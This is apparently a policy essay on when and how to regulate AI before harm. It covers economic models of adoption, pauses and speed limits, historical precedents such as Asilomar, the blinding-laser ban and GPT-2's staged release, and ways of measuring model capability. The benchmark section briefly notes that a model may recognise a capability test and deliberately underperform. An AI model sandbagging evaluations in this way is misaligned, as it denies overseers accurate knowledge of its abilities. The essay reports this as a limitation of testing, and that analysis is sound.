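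Unregulated firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, social media companies could profit from AI-written disinformation that does serious harm to democracy, and so be among the first users when they should be among the last. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but officials would need very detailed information to set the rates. A simpler rule would ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allow it in the others. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, when firms ignore part of the damage, some rule of this kind is better than no regulation.

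Taken literally, their assumption about learning means society would learn just as much about a technology if nobody used it. They defend it as a simplification, since people can often recognise possible misuses before a technology is widespread. But they accept that early adoption might help people learn, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors.

### When people learn by using the technology

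Joshua Gans's *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) replaces that assumption. His model has two periods, and people can discover harm in the first only if they use AI. The chance of discovering it rises with use. If half the economy adopts a harmful AI system, the chance is 50%.

Suppose that using AI throughout the economy brings benefits of 10 per period, but that a harmful AI system also does 40 of damage per period. The government puts the chance of harm at 28%. Over a single period, AI would not be worth using, because the expected damage of 11.2 exceeds the benefit. With two periods, full use in the first reveals whether the system is harmful, and the government can stop using it if it is. The government therefore accepts an expected loss of 1.2 in the first period for a 72% chance of gaining 10 in the second. The expected total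 is 7.2 − 1.2 = 6, so a government that is pessimistic about AI should still adopt it immediately.

This relies on being able to stop using AI. If adoption is irreversible, full use in the first period leads to an expected loss of 1.2 in each of the two periods, or 2.4 in total. Adopting AI in half the economy gives the government an even chance of discovering a harm before the other half is committed, and has an expected gain of 0.3, slightly better than not using AI.

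However, irreversibility doesn't always favor starting small to learn. A government that is optimistic about AI would adopt it everywhere if it expected to learn nothing, but the prospect of learning, whether from use or from a laboratory, gives it a reason to hold some adoption back. If adoption is reversible and all the learning happens in a laboratory, learning doesn't affect the first decision, which depends only on whether AI is worth using in the first period.

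Gans thinks laboratories are good at testing products such as drugs and building materials, which behave much the same way outside the lab, but worse at predicting how people will respond to AI. An early trial in schools might show that AI demotivates students, even though it could also give them new ways to learn in the longer term. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once millions of them use it.

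The case for learning by use is much weaker for catastrophes, because society gets the information by suffering the harm. If the possible loss in the three-period example were 10,000 instead of 1,000, waiting would cost 100.4, while permanent controls would still cost only 12. Gans's model is mainly about less extreme harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity.

Gans also suggests preparations that do not slow AI down. One is a digital library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can alter. If somebody later used AI to forge an old photograph, people could check whether the library had a copy from before such forgeries were possible. This only works if somebody builds the library in advance. In a Project Syndicate commentary, Gans (2024) recommends making AI adoption easier to reverse. With the numbers above, reversibility raises the expected gain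 from 0.3 to 6.

### Trials before release

A government may be able to learn about an AI system's risks from its use without exposing everyone to them. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to approve or withdraw the system. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that a tax on harm would work less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

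The three-period example shows why trials are attractive. Suppose a trial with one-twentieth of the users is enough to reveal the truth, and losses and control costs are proportional to the number of users. The trial has an expected loss of 0.5, controls for everyone else cost 3.8, and later controls add the usual 0.4. The total is 4.7, almost as low as with laboratory research.

However, a small trial cannot reveal every danger. A chatbot that changes how a whole country argues about politics may look harmless with a thousand users. A small trial can also cause a large loss, since a single user could start an epidemic.

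### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In practice, people learn both by using a technology and by waiting, and companies usually know more than regulators. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works under these conditions. They assume that scaling up is irreversible and that the company wants to scale up more than society would like, either because the company ignores some of the harm or because it receives too much of the gain. The regulator does not know exactly what the company knows or wants.

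They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might allow an AI agent 10,000 users in its first month and 100,000 in its second, but hold the number at 10,000 if reports of serious harm come in. The company can go more slowly, and it pays no tax or fee as long as it stays within the limit. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information.

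This rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, meaning that no other rule does better when the company's knowledge and motives are as unhelpful as possible. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can beat the path the regulator would choose for itself. If the company knows more, it may see bad news and stop below the cap. Because the company is less cautious than society, news bad enough to stop the company would also give society a reason to stop. The company's extra knowledge can therefore improve on the regulator's path but not make the outcome worse.

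Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if there are finitely many possible scales, this is the only rule that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator would never later want to change. Some other rules give the same guarantee but reward the company for scaling all the way up to the cap. The regulator would later want to cancel those rewards so that a company with bad news would stop sooner.

A guarantee about the worst case may not be very reassuring, because in the model, a company that became certain its technology was harmful would not want to scale it up. But a company that profits from harmful technology would go as fast as the cap allowed. Safety would then depend entirely on what the regulator knew, and a regulator with poor information would set a poor cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

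In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter that asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a lot. But a few years without a rare disaster are weak evidence that it isn't coming. With Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, three such years would only lower the chance that it is coming from 20% to about 18%.

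### Pauses and the productivity of safety research

Many people who want to slow AI down hope to make it safer in the meantime. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that slowing down could give safety researchers another year or two to work. The value of that time depends on how much safer each month of research makes AI, which nobody has measured.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies a regulator who makes two promises under uncertainty. The first is a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe in any month. The forecasting group AI Futures Project has suggested 1% per company as an example. The second is that no advance in AI will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

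Li Gan tests the promises in a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. The scenario begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top experts at almost all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of making people permanently lose control of AI.

Without any safety research during this period, the final system would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows. Meeting the ceiling would require halving the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even if the company uses all its computing power for safety research, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. If safety research were less than 0.57 (17.2 ÷ 30) times as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could keep both promises.

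Li Gan also finds a plan that works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The company does only safety research for a year, then develops AI at the speed it originally planned. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development takes one-eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Under this plan, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any plan would work.

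During a pause, researchers learn how to make every later system safer, but the company continues to run its current system, which could itself cause a catastrophe. The value of pausing for another month is mA − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the danger still ahead and w is the monthly danger from the current system. At the start of the scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A total danger of 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The value is positive because the first system is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. It turns negative around month 16, when the current system is very dangerous and little danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

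It is sometimes better to delay a pause. If the productivity of safety research triples as AI improves, and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start a one-year pause moves to about month 9. But waiting that long is no use if the danger has passed the ceiling by then.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development can increase the risk of catastrophe. Limiting development to a small share of computing power would raise that risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer with each dangerous system. But a one-year pause at the start would reduce it by 4.7 points, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and the company would then pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. This assumes that advancing faster does not make each step more dangerous. If it does, the faster progress after a pause could add to the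 risk.

These figures depend on one group's judgments, and others disagree. Li Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimated chance of catastrophe is 5% to 10%, far below 75%. Lower estimates leave the productivity requirements the same, but only because Li Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. With the ceiling unchanged, a less dangerous technology would need less research.

The 12-month deadline is also uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper by Li Gan, calculates that a leading developer could pause alone for about 12 months before its closest follower overtook it, whether the full-speed period was 18 months or 36. The matching results are weak evidence for the deadline, because the model takes a 12-month catch-up time as an input. The real deadline might be much shorter if, for example, the follower could steal the leader's work.

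### Growth against the risk of extinction

Even a government that knew all the probabilities would have to decide how much danger to accept in return for growth. The economist Charles Jones studies this choice in *The AI Dilemma*, using a model in which AI speeds up growth but might cause human extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that the acceptable level of danger depends largely on how risk-averse people are and on whether there is a limit to how much more wealth can improve their lives.

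Suppose there is a limit to how good life can be, and life today is 90% as good as that limit. Then even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk of extinction above 10%, because a 90% chance of the best possible life is worth no more than the certainty of the present one. If there is no limit, fast enough growth could justify a larger risk. Jones's model therefore helps explain why people who agree about the danger of AI can still want different risk thresholds. It doesn't include learning about the danger over time, so it is less useful for deciding whether to wait.

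### Fixed thresholds, gradual limits and pauses

The models support different kinds of rule.

| Model | Fixed threshold | Gradual limit | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can be better than no rule | Best choice, starting with the safest sectors | Can make sense at first, since time alone brings knowledge |
| Gans | May prevent the use that would reveal harm | Useful when adoption is hard to reverse | Helps people learn only if laboratories can study the danger |
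| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Weaker if it ignores new evidence | Best worst-case guarantee | Justified while the evidence supports a cap that does not rise |
| Li Gan | A ceiling on danger is feasible only if safety research is productive enough | Can add danger if safety research achieves little | Usually best early, with the computing power going to safety research |

The table may seem unfavorable to fixed thresholds partly because the economists' models all assume that the technology or its use grows smoothly, with no level of capability at which the danger suddenly jumps. If a slightly better AI model could complete a cyberattack that every earlier one had failed to finish, a threshold at that level would be more useful than a limit that rose by the same amount every month. A threshold is also easier to write into law and to check, and it could serve as the starting point for a gradual limit,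 leaving developers free to scale up less capable systems.

A fixed rule also leaves either the risk or the schedule uncertain. In Li Gan's scenario, a rule that fixes how a company divides its computing power has a predictable effect on the schedule, but the risk depends on how well safety research works. With a ceiling on risk, the schedule depends on that research instead. If the research is half as productive as assumed, keeping to the ceiling delays AI by 25 months, and at a quarter of the assumed productivity the delay is 52 months. A government that says it will accept neither more risk nor more delay is assuming that the research will go well.

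The choice between these rules depends on numbers that are mostly guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance of disaster at 20%, double a median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. They also assume, without data, that half the sectors would be stuck. Whether faster progress is a reason to slow down depends on how quickly damage grows with AI's capabilities, which no one knows.

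Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to narrow. Researchers could use records of past AI harms to count how many had shown up in laboratory tests before release and how many appeared only in use. They could also study how often schools and companies that adopt AI later give it up, and what doing so costs them. It would be much harder to find out how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

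## Past technologies that were regulated before harm

People have tried to govern several technologies before they did serious harm. Supporters of early action most often cite the controls on genetic engineering in the 1970s and the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. Both are well regarded, but the cases of nanotechnology, leaded petrol and an early AI model called GPT-2 make it less clear that acting early works.

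### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They saw the new ability to move genes between very different species as a threshold. John Morrow and colleagues, for example, put frog genes into bacteria. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), this experiment increased fears that cancer-causing or drug-resistance genes could escape from a laboratory, but also encouraged entrepreneurs. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls wider fears of new plagues, altered human evolution and irreversible environmental damage.

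In July 1974 a group of American scientists asked their colleagues around the world to voluntarily stop certain recombinant DNA experiments. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that many scientists doubted the danger was real, but everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California to decide what should happen next. They had very little data, and some well-known participants objected, but they concluded that research should continue under strict guidelines.

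The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research on recombinant DNA, issued its guidelines in 1976. They prohibited some experiments and graded the rest by expected danger. The safest work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while the most dangerous permitted work needed a sealed laboratory. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Some AI companies later modelled their safety levels on biological containment.

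Officials relaxed the guidelines on recombinant DNA research as evidence came in. By 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated, and pupils in good high schools were doing some of them. Berg and Singer write that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. They accept that those who had seen no risk were right.

The record stayed clean after officials relaxed the containment rules, which is good evidence that most of the experiments were never very dangerous. The pause and the early guidelines therefore probably prevented little harm. A clean record under strict containment alone would not prove much, because the containment might have prevented the accidents.

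Berg and Singer defend the precautions on recombinant DNA research. Nobody could be sure of the risk in 1974, and they think that by acting openly, scientists avoided restrictive national legislation and got rules that officials were willing to loosen. They contrast this with environmental rules, which sometimes arrive only after dramatic harm or stay in force long after a risk has proved minimal. Both helped raise the alarm, so they are not neutral judges. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg as unwilling to answer when asked whether he regretted raising the alarm, given the pause in research and the public outcry that followed.

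Not all the rules loosened, and Berg and Singer complain that crops with a few precisely known genetic changes still faced stricter requirements than conventionally bred crops, whose genetic changes are likely to be unknown. Regulators had tied those requirements to a technique, and they outlasted much of the original worry about it. Asilomar's organisers also deliberately left out ethical and legal questions, partly because they thought the relevant uses were too speculative. This probably made agreement easier, but it left questions such as genetic discrimination for others to address later.

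### Blinding laser weapons

The ban on blinding laser weapons is a rarer case, because governments prohibited the weapon before anyone had used it on the battlefield. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, calls it the first such ban since 1868, when a group of states outlawed exploding bullets. Doswald-Beck took part in the negotiations as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross.

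Sweden and Switzerland first proposed declaring blinding laser weapons illegal in 1986, but most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held four meetings of experts on how the lasers worked, what they did to the eye and how people coped with sudden blindness. Some states argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill one. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure that compared the lasers to the poison gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War.

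Seeing real products finally moved many governments to act. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. An American rifle-mounted laser could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign because officials could no longer dismiss the danger as a distant prospect.

The United States opposed a ban on blinding laser weapons until it abruptly reversed its position in 1995. On 31 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), it approved a contract for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser. The next day the Secretary of Defense announced support for negotiating a ban, and in October the army had to cancel the laser. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, attributes the reversal to top decision-makers in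 the Clinton administration.

The resulting protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide weapons, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, and the final text does not ban it. As of July 2024 the protocol had 110 parties, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

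The ban on blinding laser weapons seems to have worked. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* credits the ban's stigma with helping to ensure that nobody has produced the weapons or used them in war. The claim about production is slightly too strong, since Doswald-Beck notes that British warships carried a blinding laser in the early 1980s. But the United States cancelled its programme within days of the final negotiations, and Norinco apparently withdrew its product. This is unusually direct evidence that a campaign for early rules changed what people built.

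Human Rights Watch presents the ban on permanently blinding lasers as a model for prohibiting autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Crootof (2015) disagrees in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. Drawing on two historical studies, Crootof lists twelve traits that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, such as a clear scope, detectable violations and other ways to do the same military job. Blinding lasers had many of these traits. Their effects were well understood, and lasers that dazzle people temporarily can often do the same job. Only one of the twelve traits, public campaigning, favored a ban on autonomous weapons.

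Human Rights Watch argues that a ban on autonomous weapons is more urgent because the weapons are revolutionary. That may be right, but urgency does not make states more willing to give up something they find useful. The ban on blinding lasers is better seen as evidence that governments can agree in advance to give up a narrow use of a technology that they can replace. A promise never to let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would resemble the laser ban far more than a ban on powerful AI models would.

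### Nanotechnology

In the 2000s governments worked hard to anticipate the effects of nanotechnology, but few specific rules followed. The field deals with very small structures, and the usual threshold was 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), because materials can behave differently below roughly that size. Fears ranged from self-copying machines that would consume the natural world to tiny particles that would damage people's lungs, and some campaigners wanted a moratorium.

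Governments mostly responded by paying for research. A 2003 American law made ethical and social questions part of the national nanotechnology programme, and public money funded a research centre that Guston directed. Nordmann's critique of speculative ethics also came out of these debates. In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended in 2004 that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, even if the same substance was already sold in a coarser form.

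The rules written specifically for nanomaterials were modest. The European Union has required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials since 2013. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried a voluntary reporting scheme in 2008 and in 2017 adopted a rule requiring one-time reports from manufacturers. General laws on chemicals and workplaces covered much of the rest.

Size was also a poor proxy for danger. In 2008 researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice, while short or tangled ones did not. The researchers knew what to look for because asbestos fibres, which are also long and thin, were already known to be harmful. This fits Parson's observation that new technologies often do harm through known mechanisms. In 2006 about a hundred people in Germany had breathing problems after using a spray called "Magic Nano". The spray turned out to contain no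 nanoparticles, so a rule based on particle size would have missed it.

The lack of specific rules for nanotechnology could mean that governments failed to act on a sound warning, or that research and general law were a sensible response to an exaggerated one. No disaster on the feared scale has occurred, which favors the second view. But diseases caused by inhaled fibres can take decades to appear, so it may be too early to know whether the people who make these materials have been harmed. Nanotechnology is still a useful case because a history made up of memorable disasters would leave out predictions that came to little.

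### Leaded petrol

Governments, by contrast, controlled leaded petrol only after it had done enormous harm, even though doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In 1924, five workers died after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey.

The response resembled Asilomar. The company that sold the additive suspended sales in 1925, and the US Surgeon General called a conference of scientists, companies and labour representatives. A committee then studied 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, over about seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might be harmful, and sales resumed. The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz describe how the industry came to fund most of the later research, including the work of Kehoe, whose mistaken limit for safe exposure Collingridge later criticised.

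Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. He was essentially describing Collingridge's dilemma, 55 years before Collingridge's book. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s, and Americans' average blood lead level fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

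A voluntary pause and a meeting of experts don't guarantee a good result. After Asilomar, strict controls on recombinant DNA research stayed in place until there was evidence for relaxing them. Sales of leaded gasoline, however, resumed after a seven-month study that was too short to answer the most important question, which was how decades of exposure would affect people.

### GPT-2's staged release

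OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. The threshold was its ability to write several coherent paragraphs on request. OpenAI at first withheld the full model because it feared people would use it for things like fake news, spam and impersonation. The model was weak by later standards. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that its longer texts often turned into gibberish.

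OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2 over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals gave researchers time to weigh the risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* included a sort of trigger, though a vague one. The company planned to publish the largest version within a few months, but said that misuse of the previous version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change this plan.

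Among OpenAI's partners, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found its writing. The second-smallest version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Others had published larger models by then, so withholding GPT-2 no longer did much to limit access to such technology. OpenAI completed the staged release anyway to give the field an example to follow. Oren Etzioni, who led a rival research institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual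 process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

In 2025 OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as outsized caution, which it attributed to a belief that very advanced AI would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, said that none of the caution depended on expecting a jump. He worried that OpenAI was now demanding overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back. The 2019 documents fit Brundage's account better, because comparing each version with a slightly larger one makes most sense if danger is expected to grow gradually.

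Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later compared the decision to a financial trade, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a similar model for about $20. In a passage quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark recommends choosing a few policies that would be good in any future rather than betting confidently on one forecast, partly because governments rarely give back powers they have acquired. The special rules for genetically modified crops support that last claim, but the relaxed rules for laboratories are a good counterexample.

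### Does technology advance in jumps?

Governments can watch and respond if a technology advances gradually, but if it advances in jumps, they have to prepare well before any sign of danger. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the history of technologies that seemed likely to have had them.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it arrived. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

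*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities, plus 53 that caused smaller or less certain ones. One of the ten was the invention of nuclear weapons. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half to about twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But some famous inventions caused no jump in the trends examined. Penicillin, for instance, caused none in syphilis deaths, which were already falling quickly before it came into wide use.

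About a third (32%) of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and these jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. Most progress was therefore gradual, even in trends chosen because they looked likely to jump, and AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately classed 12 of 50 technologies as having big discontinuities. Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but not rare enough for governments to ignore.

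The study provides less evidence about AI itself. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of chess programs or the accuracy of image recognition, but the chess data end in 2018 and the image data in 2012. Neither trend covers language models, the subject of most current proposals.

Grace's most useful finding for regulators is that gradual progress can produce a sudden effect. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but they could not cross the Atlantic nonstop until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the fastest passenger ship. The speed record for crossing the ocean jumped, although planes' speed and range had been growing for years. Grace thinks people could have predicted a similar jump, from the first intercontinental missiles, by tracking the speed of rockets.

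A cyberattack with ten steps could work the same way. If one failure ruins the attack, a model that completes each step 70% of the time succeeds about 3% of the time, and one that completes each step 95% of the time succeeds about 60% of the time. Testing the separate steps as well as the complete attack would give early warning of a danger that might otherwise seem to appear suddenly.

Grace also noticed that discontinuities often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, 14 had a discontinuity at the same time as one of those changes. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a government that sees one surprising advance should bring its next review forward.

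### What a handful of cases can show

The historical cases are hard to interpret, mainly because prevented harm usually leaves no trace. Suppose governments put early controls on ten technologies, each of which would otherwise have had a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Even without the controls, there would have been a 35% chance of no disaster. A historian who saw ten controlled technologies and no disasters could not tell whether the controls had prevented any or only cost money. Cancelled products, as with the lasers, are better evidence because they show that the rules changed behaviour, but they don't show how much harm the products would have done.

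Famous cases are also a poor sample, because people choose them to support an argument and already know how they turned out. Supporters of early action rarely cite the 1899 agreement in which several states banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907 aircraft were improving and major powers were generally no longer willing to renew the ban, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya. Leaded petrol is famous because Henderson's warning was right, while people who dislike alarmism often cite recombinant DNA because the alarm was mistaken. Scientists in 1925 and 1975 did not know whether the warnings would prove correct, so neither case shows how likely a new warning is to be correct.

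AI differs from these technologies in ways that mostly make early control harder. Negotiators could distinguish lasers that blind from lasers that measure distance, but AI is general-purpose, and the same language model can write a poem or a fraudulent email. The NIH could make its guidelines a condition of research grants, but private companies pay for most of the leading work in AI, so grant conditions would not reach it. One difference makes regulation easier: only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so there are fewer developers to supervise than there were biology laboratories.

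That advantage may not last, because a finished model is easy to copy. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to later publish the model's weights, the files needed to run it. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Biologists could use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive an escape, but a leaked model works as well on a stranger's computer as on the developer's. A staged release therefore gives people time to prepare only if the developer can keep the weights secure until it publishes them.

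## Tests, trials and forecasts of AI capability

To judge how close AI is to a dangerous ability today, governments need evidence about the models themselves, which the history of lasers and leaded petrol can't provide. Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, measures of the longest tasks a model can complete, trials that compare how people perform with and without a model, and AI companies' internal assessments. Officials can then use forecasts to estimate how much time remains to respond. Much of the evidence is getting harder to collect as models improve.

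### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A hacking benchmark might contain 100 programs, each with a hidden flaw, and score a model by how many it finds. Benchmarks are fairly cheap to run and test every model on the same tasks, so a legislator could easily use one as a trigger, for instance by requiring safeguards once a model finds 50 of the 100 flaws.

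Models can become too capable for a benchmark to be useful before officials have agreed what to do with it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with a difficult strategy video game to winning over 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty. A regulator who took a year to design a test around that game would have finished after the game stopped being useful as a test.

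Benchmarks can also contain wrong answers or ambiguous questions, and models may have been trained on the answers. Epoch AI, the research group where Mantell and Stewart work, recently checked eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

Even a sound benchmark may not predict how well a model does real work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks taken from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet do its staff's jobs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test, in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The models' best attempts produced 15% of the improvement that the human method did, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.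 This is good evidence that AI could not yet replace those researchers, though the test covers only one method. It doesn't rule out that AI makes researchers much faster.

A low score on a capability test is weaker evidence than a high one. A model that finds 60 flaws can clearly find flaws, but one that finds none may have been given poor instructions, or may have recognised the test and held back. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, has a section on the second possibility. A trigger based on a benchmark is therefore more likely to miss a dangerous model than to flag a harmless one, at least if the benchmark resembles the real danger.

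### The length of tasks a model can complete

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, developed a measure called the time horizon, which has no maximum score. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model may take much less time than people do, or more.

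METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve, which in simple form is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

The relevant time horizon depends on how reliable the user needs the model to be. A hospital that needs 99% reliability could trust this model only with tasks of up to about ten minutes. A criminal may accept a 20% success rate, because ten independent attempts at a 64-hour task would give an 89% chance of at least one success. The same model could therefore be of limited use to an employer and still pose a serious threat.

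METR first estimated in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. It warns that the faster trend could be an artefact, because the tasks cover only coding and AI companies have concentrated on coding.

Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that policymakers should pay more attention to the slope of this curve than to whether the horizon is currently 12 or 16 hours. The arithmetic supports Fox. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, a model would reach 167 hours in about 12 months from 16 hours, or 13 months from 12 hours. If it doubles every seven months, this would take about 24 or 27 months. An error about the current level shifts the date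 by one to three months, while an error about the slope, which is also the part most likely to change, shifts it by a year or more.

The measure also needs longer tasks as models improve. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, the estimate of its horizon depends on the few that remain or on extending the curve beyond the data. Longer tasks are expensive to add. If METR paid three experts $100 an hour to attempt each of 50 month-long tasks, it would spend about $2.5 million before testing any models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

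### Trials with and without a model

Controlled trials can measure how much a model helps people, which tests of the model alone cannot show. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, or randomly choose the tasks for which people can use it. The difference in results is an estimate of marginal risk, which Casado wanted regulators to establish.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports one of the largest such trials. In summer 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience biology tasks chosen for their relevance to biological weapons risk. Half could use the internet and AI models, and the other half only the internet. About 5.2% of the group with AI (roughly four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it (roughly five people). The difference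 was not significant.

The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered these novices' chances or more than doubled them. This trial would therefore not have settled whether to apply a rule that required safeguards for any model that doubled novices' success. By the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had also replaced the models the participants used.

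In 2025 METR asked 16 experienced software developers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

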